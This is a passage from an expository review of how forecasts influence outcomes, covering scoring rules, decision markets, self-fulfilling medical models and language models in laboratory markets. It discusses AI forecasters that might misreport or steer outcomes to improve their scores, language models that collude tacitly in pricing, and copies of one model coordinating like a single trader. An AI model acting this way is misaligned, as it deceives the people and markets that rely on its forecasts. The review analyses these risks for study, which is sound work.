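| 100 | 9.95 | 9.80 | 90% |

Competition corrects the CRPS's weakness, but it takes many more traders than under the log score. Ten traders paid by the CRPS come only slightly closer to the accurate spread of 10 than two traders paid by the log score.

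Subtracting another trader's score, as typical market scoring rules do, matters when traders can influence the outcome, because the other trader's score also depends on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not matter for this game, but that is true only if traders can't affect the outcome. In the inflation example with a slope of 0.3, two equal traders paid by their own Brier scores produce a market forecast of 62.7%. If each is paid their own score minus the other's, the market forecast is 60%, which is accurate.

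The model also assumes that everyone knows how outcomes respond to the forecast, that nobody has private information, and that trading happens only once. Real markets exist largely because people know different things, so the result describes how size affects incentives but does not predict how any particular exchange would behave.

### One dominant forecaster

Suppose a single AI system controls half the capital in the inflation market and very small traders hold the rest, with each paid by its own Brier score. In equilibrium, the AI reports 62.2% and the small traders report 60.4%, which is the true probability. The market forecast is 61.3%, so the small traders are more accurate than the market as a whole. Readers might follow them instead, but as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the outcome would then depend on different forecasts from those in the model.

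*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this kind of dominance directly. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its predictions. Measuring it requires estimating a causal effect, but not defining the market or knowing the firm's aims.

At an equilibrium between firms, a firm with power $P$ provably has an expected loss at most $LP$ above the lowest achievable on the data as they stand, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. $L$ is 1 for the CRPS and 20 for a 90% interval score. The log score of a normal forecast has no finite $L$ unless outcomes are bounded, so the bound applies to it only in that case.

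Suppose one firm supplies every house buyer's forecast and can move sale prices by up to 10 points on average. Its power is 10, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about its accuracy. If 100 firms each serve a random hundredth of the buyers, each has a power of 0.1, and its CRPS divergence is at most 0.1 if it can publish any distribution. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable forecast, whereas a single firm would choose the performatively optimal one.

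If the 100 firms collude, their power adds up and they behave like a monopoly again. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one way this could happen, but AI systems may collude without a common owner. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating, and that reasoning language models tacitly collude in pricing games even when told not to. It also argues that a market should count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. A hundred trading accounts that run the same model may look like a crowd of small traders, but if they coordinate, their combined share determines how far they will misreport.

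### Acting on the world after a bet

The forecasters discussed so far influence outcomes only through what people read, but a trader can also bet on an outcome and then act to bring it about. Paying the difference between two scores does not prevent this. Suppose two forecasters would honestly report a 60% chance that inflation will exceed 2%, but one of them runs a retail chain large enough to push it above that level. If that forecaster reports 100% and then raises its prices, its Brier loss is zero and its rival's is 0.16. The problem remains even if each trader has only a small share of the market, because a small trader can still have power outside it. Limiting the size of bets does reduce what a trader can earn from sabotage.

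Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo addressed this problem in 2009 by looking for payments that never reward harmful actions. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes their notion of a "principal-aligned" mechanism, using the example of a software release that is desirable to speed up. Suppose a developer has forecast a 20% chance that the software will ship on time. Under the Brier score, the developer's loss is 0.64 if it ships on time and 0.04 if it doesn't, which rewards delay. A bonus of 1 for shipping on time lowers the loss in that case to −0.36. With that bonus, shipping on time improves the total by $2p$ for any forecast $p$, so delay is never profitable.

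Every developer who could cause a delay needs such a bonus, which helps explain why protection can be expensive. Shi and co-authors show that, with $n$ forecasters, the principal may have to pay up to $n$ times as much as it would if none of them could influence the outcome.

The bonus can also worsen the distortion when the forecast itself influences the outcome. Adding it to the Brier score is equivalent to dropping the outcome term $y$, which raised the best inflation report from 0.675 to 1. If an optimistic forecast motivates the team, the bonus gives the developer a reason to exaggerate. The bonus removes only the reward for sabotage, and competition between equally informed forecasters removes only the reward for a misleading forecast. For some questions, no payment may be safe enough. Chen, Peng and co-authors conclude that contracts that give traders a reason to cause the event should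 not be listed.

### Decision markets

A decision market uses prices to choose between actions. For example, a government could open one market for growth under budget A and another for growth under budget B, adopt the budget with the higher price, and cancel all trades in the other market. The problem with a single adviser also arises here, in a different form. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes, citing Othman and Sandholm, that in some of these markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

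The example with unequal advisers shows how, with the earlier market price in place of the poorly informed rival's forecast. Suppose the market for A is accurate, but the market for B stands at N(0.5, 1²) instead of N(1.5, 1²). A trader who corrects B's price earns nothing, because the government still chooses A and cancels the trade. If the trader instead raises B's mean to just over 2%, the government chooses B and the trader expects to earn 0.20.

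The standard remedy is the same as for a single adviser. The government gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides each payment by the probability of the action it took. Competition under Hudson's rule makes random decisions unnecessary, but only if the forecasters know the same things. That condition suits several instances of one AI model better than a public market, whose main purpose is to combine what different people know.

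Traders may also care which decision is made. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of companies that base strategy on internal prediction markets, where the employees who trade often want a particular decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists compensating for such interests among the current remedies, along with proxy forecasts, random choice and joint scoring.

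Della Penna's own contribution covers the case where a language model reads an adviser's report and then judges whether the advice was good, so the adviser can influence its own grade. If the report can shift the probability of any grade by at most $\varepsilon$, and the grade can change the payment by at most $L$, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. If honesty was worth \$94 and the grade could change the payment by \$1,000, honesty would remain more profitable as long as $\varepsilon$ was below 4.7%. Larger payments don't help, because they raise the value of manipulating the grade in proportion. Della Penna's method doesn't prevent collusion or stop one adviser from entering many copies of itself.

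### Scoring against a peer's report

Another option is peer prediction, which pays each forecaster for predicting another forecaster's report rather than the outcome. A forecaster paid this way gains nothing from making the outcome more predictable, as long as the other forecaster has already committed to a report.

Song and colleagues use the CRPS for this in the soil-carbon market described earlier, where a landowner can dry the soil to raise the sensors' readings. Each reporter submits a normal distribution for the true carbon level. The mechanism adds the variance of the peer's known measurement noise to the reported variance and scores the result against the peer's reported mean. If a reporter submits N(20, 3²) and the peer's noise has a standard deviation of 4, the scored forecast is N(20, 5²). If the peer then reports 25, the CRPS is 3.01. Because the CRPS is strictly proper, reporters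 do best by reporting their true beliefs if the other reporters are honest and the landowner has not interfered.

To catch a landowner who dries the soil, the mechanism compares sensors that react differently to dryness. Suppose that drying raises one sensor's reading by $s$ and another's by half as much. If they read 24 and 22, and we ignore noise, the true level must be 20 and $s$ must be 4. If both sensors reacted equally, the readings would look the same as those from a site with more carbon. Song and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that a penalty based on the reports can make honesty strictly best for the landowner if and only if the sensors' sensitivities are not all equal. When they are all equal, this is impossible under any payment rule that uses only the reports and does not pay an honest landowner less for having more carbon, whichever score the reporters face.

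The estimation step was tested with eight machine-learning models on 37,280 European soil samples. In simulations based on the models' measured noise and sensitivity, standard ways of combining the readings overstated carbon by 31% to 57% at the highest level of manipulation. The method that also estimates the drying understated it by 1.3% on average. When the trained models were run on altered spectra, the method's estimates were 17% to 26% too high at every level of moisture because the models were biased.

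This robustness reduces accuracy. When the landowner is honest, the method's average error is 57% of the true value, compared with 24% for a simple weighted average. If the market instead pays on the weighted average and relies on penalties, it detects manipulation equal to a fifth of the true value only 7.7% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. Deterring a gain of \$483 would then require the landowner to put up a deposit of \$17,785. The sensitivities come from a simulated wetting of the soil, and a landowner could look for another treatment that affects all sensors alike.

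Collusion is a limitation here too. If all eight reporters add the same amount to their reports, every peer score and the estimated manipulation stay the same, but the landowner receives more credit. A smaller group that tries this scores lower, because its reports move away from those of its honest peers. Collusion would be more serious for a public inflation forecast, because the peer scores would not tie the agreed figure to actual inflation, and unions and the central bank would still react to it.

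## What is observed in policy, medicine and markets

Most of the incentives described so far come from theory and simulation. In practice, there is far more evidence on whether forecasts change outcomes than on whether forecasters misreport because their reward favours doing so.

### Accurate medical forecasts that do harm

Hospitals use prediction models to decide whom to treat, so a forecast can change a patient's outcome by changing their treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. The hospital reserves it for those with the best chance of surviving six months, which a model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing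 tumours get a poor forecast and no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the model's record. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 50%.

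| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a random survivor had a higher forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse, and this model meets both definitions.

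The Brier score, which their analysis does not cover, also improves, even though the forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high. For that group, the error adds 0.04 of divergence, but the entropy falls from 0.24 to 0.16 because more patients die. If the hospital kept whichever model scored best after deployment, it would favour models like this one.

If the hospital instead treated everyone with a forecast above 30%, the forecaster could choose between two accurate forecasts for fast-growing tumours. A forecast of 40% would lead to treatment and 40% survival, while a forecast of 20% would lead to no treatment and 20% survival. A forecaster that minimised its expected Brier score would choose 20%.

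Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, it has not changed any treatment decision that affects outcomes. In the example, a calibration check would show that only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. If the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new forecast of 20% would be correct, but the patients would still go untreated.

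Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom the model selects for treatment.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
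| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results assume that the model uses a single yes/no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The study used no patient data, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

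*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how retraining can make the harm worse. In its example, a hospital denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, they die without the life support, and the retrained model puts the group's chance at 0%. A model's success can also make it look inaccurate. If a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the model appears to overestimate the risk, and the hospital may stop using it.

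Even a forecast that does not change the outcome can make it harder to learn from outcomes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves the system with less data.

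In all these medical examples, the harm comes from how people use the forecast. None of them involves a forecaster that misreports to improve its score.

### Public forecasts and policy

Effects on policy are harder to isolate because governments and markets react to many signals at once. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid-19 forecast that triggers social distancing, but this is a stylised case and not a measured effect. Epidemic forecasters who forecast only over short horizons to limit their influence also make that influence harder to measure.

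Interest rates show how hard it is to tell whether a forecast changed the outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) discusses CME FedWatch, which turns futures prices into probabilities for the US Federal Reserve's decisions. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the implied probability of a rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in one day. Traders and firms used the new probability to reprice risk and hedge. This shows that news changed the forecast and that people acted on the forecast. To show that the forecast changed the interest rate, we would need to know what the Federal Reserve would have done without it.

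Some policy forecasters have no score to exploit. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, does not pay its participants for accuracy, although they may care about their reputations.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, researchers know exactly how forecasts affect the outcome because they write the rule. Participants in a "learning-to-forecast" experiment predict a price and earn money for accuracy, and their average forecast determines the price.

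Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, describe a version that Heemeijer and colleagues published in 2009. Six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds. They see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not one another's. If their average forecast is $\bar p$, the price is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Positive feedback:}\quad & p = \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p + 3) + \epsilon,\\
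\text{Negative feedback:}\quad & p = \tfrac{20}{21}(123 - \bar p) + \epsilon,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Positive feedback resembles a share or housing market, in which people buy more when they expect prices to rise. Negative feedback resembles a market for crops, in which farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. An average forecast of 60 is accurate in both markets.

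The slopes are 20/21 under positive feedback and −20/21 under negative feedback, so the two markets are equally sensitive to the forecast. If everyone repeated the last price, either market would take about 47 rounds to close 90% of the gap to 60. In the human experiments, prices settled quickly near 60 under negative feedback but converged slowly under positive feedback. In related experiments, positive feedback often produced bubbles.

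This is partly because people average their last forecast with the last price. Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of 40 and then moves halfway to the last price. Under negative feedback, the first price is about 79 and the next forecast is 59.5, which is almost exactly right. Under positive feedback, the first price is about 41 and the next forecast is only 40.5. People who extrapolate trends cause a different problem under positive feedback, because forecasting that prices will keep rising helps to raise them.

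Each participant earns

$$\max\left\{1300 - \tfrac{1300}{49}(p-\hat p)^2,\; 0\right\}$$

points per round, where $\hat p$ is their own forecast. An error of 7 or more earns nothing. This payment gives them no reason to misreport within a round, because forecasts move only the mean of the price and leave its spread unchanged. The experiment therefore answers the first question clearly but cannot tell us much about the second.

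An earlier design, published by Hommes and colleagues in 2008, does reward a little steering. Participants forecast the next round's price, and their average forecast sets the current price:

$$p_t = \frac{\bar p_{t+1} + 3}{1.05}.$$

Participants can use their forecast for the next round to pull the current price towards the forecast they already made for it. Suppose the price is heading for 5 above that earlier forecast, which would earn 637 points. If no one else reacts, the best response is to lower the new forecast by about 0.8. The participant then gains about 16 points over the two rounds, because the points added in the current round exceed those lost in the next. Participants do not know the exact equation, so they would struggle to find this gain.

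People in these experiments seem to follow simpler rules. Pei (2024), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, reanalysed 41,490 forecasts by 801 students in 18 experiments. The students sped up their learning mainly after errors larger than they had expected. The analysis compared several learning rules, none of which included deliberate steering.

### Language models in the same markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used the 2009 design with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. With enough memory of their earlier reasoning and enough randomness in their answers, the models reproduced the main contrast, with prices converging quickly under negative feedback and slowly under positive feedback. The models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's.

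In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran the 2008 design with 15 language models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the accurate value, for at least three rounds. The table compares the human markets with some of the markets in which all six participants were copies of one model.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
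|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 |

A model that is stable in a market made up only of its own copies can still take part in a bubble when other models are present. In markets that mixed six different models, only two of which formed bubbles among their own copies, a bubble appeared in about half of 50 runs.

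Saxena and colleagues also placed a single copy of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash's written explanations show that it predicted the other participants' forecasts and adjusted its own to match. Bubbles rose and collapsed faster in markets with Gemini-3-Flash than in markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B.

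This comes closer to exploitation than anything in the human experiments, but it does not show that the model steered the price to improve its score, because an honest forecaster would also anticipate the other forecasts to predict the price. Gemini-3-Flash had another advantage: it sometimes cited the market equation, which was not in the instructions and which it had probably learned in training. Researchers could separate prediction from steering by scoring the model in a market where its own forecast did not affect the price and checking whether it forecast differently.

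### Prediction markets

A prediction-market price is a public forecast. Nechepurenko argues that it can also become a focal point around which donors, journalists and politicians coordinate. This is most likely when a price change lasts, people consider the market credible, and no rival signal dominates.

Nechepurenko proposes an index of how likely a price change is to influence behaviour. It multiplies measures of how persistent the change is, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely positions are spread among traders. The table shows the index applied to Polymarket's price for a Trump victory in 2024.

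| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Assassination attempt on Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The estimates are rough because the underlying data did not show how concentrated traders' positions were. The index also describes the price, not how anyone responded to it. It predicts that the change after the assassination attempt would influence donors and journalists most, but Nechepurenko does not measure whether it did and calls the size of such effects an open question.

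A single vote that goes against the betting markets does not show whether the forecast affected the result. On the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain a chance of about 75%, and Leave won. The forecast may have made Remain supporters complacent, or it may just have been wrong.

Direct interference with the outcome is easier to identify. In July 2024 the basketball player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty in a US federal court over a scheme in which he left games early so that gamblers who had bet on him to perform poorly would win. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet would be said during it. Armstrong is not known to have placed a bet, but the episode shows how easily one person can decide the outcome of some bets.

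In Porter's case, the bets created a reason to change the outcome. Porter changed it through his play rather than through a published forecast, so the case is evidence of the sabotage that market designers worry about, not of misreporting.

Traders may also be able to influence how a market records the outcome. On some platforms, holders of a digital token vote on disputed results, so a trader with enough votes could help decide a bet. Nechepurenko cites disputes over geopolitical markets in 2025 as evidence that this risk is real.

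### Testing for influence

A forecasting office can test its influence by choosing some forecasts at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, develop this method for yes/no predictions. They assign each case a random prediction, record the outcomes and compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. The assignment must be random because patients with poor prognoses die more often even if no one acts on the forecasts.

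If the event has probability $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, the method needs roughly

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

cases in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two probabilities. For the patients with fast-growing tumours, whose survival is 20% or 40%, this gives 41 per group. In the inflation example with a slope of 0.3, publishing 50% or 70% leads to a true probability of 57% or 63%. The office would need 513 forecasts of each kind, which would take an annual forecaster more than a thousand years. Even then, the test would detect the influence only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases.

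Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. The placement stood in for the prediction, and the outcome was whether the customer clicked. For women's items, where placement had no significant effect overall, the test gave a false alarm in 0% to 6% of samples, depending on their size and composition. For men's items, where placement had a weak effect, the test detected it in 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. These error rates are uncertain, because they used the same test on the full data to determine which dataset contained an effect.

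The test can also miss influence that varies between cases. If a forecast raises the risk for some patients and lowers it for others, the averages may not change.

For continuous outcomes, the office should compare spreads as well as means, because the main continuous scores reward a smaller spread. If outcomes are normal, an even chance of detecting a 1% difference in standard deviation would require about 38,000 outcomes per group. Under the CRPS, influence of about that size is enough to make understating the spread by 20% advantageous. The understatement would be much easier to detect than the influence, since nominal 90% intervals would cover only 81% of outcomes. An auditor could notice this after about 50 forecasts, but the low coverage would not show whether the forecaster was exploiting its influence or was overconfident.

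Giving patients random prognoses would be unethical. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. instead recommend trials that randomly choose which doctors or hospitals have access to the model. These trials measure the model's effect on patients without giving anyone a false forecast. But they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### How good and how widely used AI forecasters are

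AI forecasters are now skilled enough for people to take their forecasts seriously. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before ("Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", AFP, October 2026). "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points a year before the spring 2026 round.

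In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, trained to forecast S&P 500 shares, outperformed every frontier model in the comparison. The existing models were too optimistic: they predicted gains in 69–76% of cases, but only 51% of the shares rose. If many investors relied on such models, their shared optimism could raise demand for shares, as high forecasts do in the laboratory markets with positive feedback.

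Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their finances. Among those who used AI, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations. These figures show that many people consult AI about money, but they do not measure how much its advice moves prices.

None of these studies shows an AI forecaster misreporting to make an outcome easier to predict. They also give the forecasters little reason to do so, because the medical models learn from past records and the laboratory markets pay very little for steering the outcome. A direct test would score a capable system on outcomes that readers of its forecasts can change, with a reward for misreporting large enough for the system to discover.
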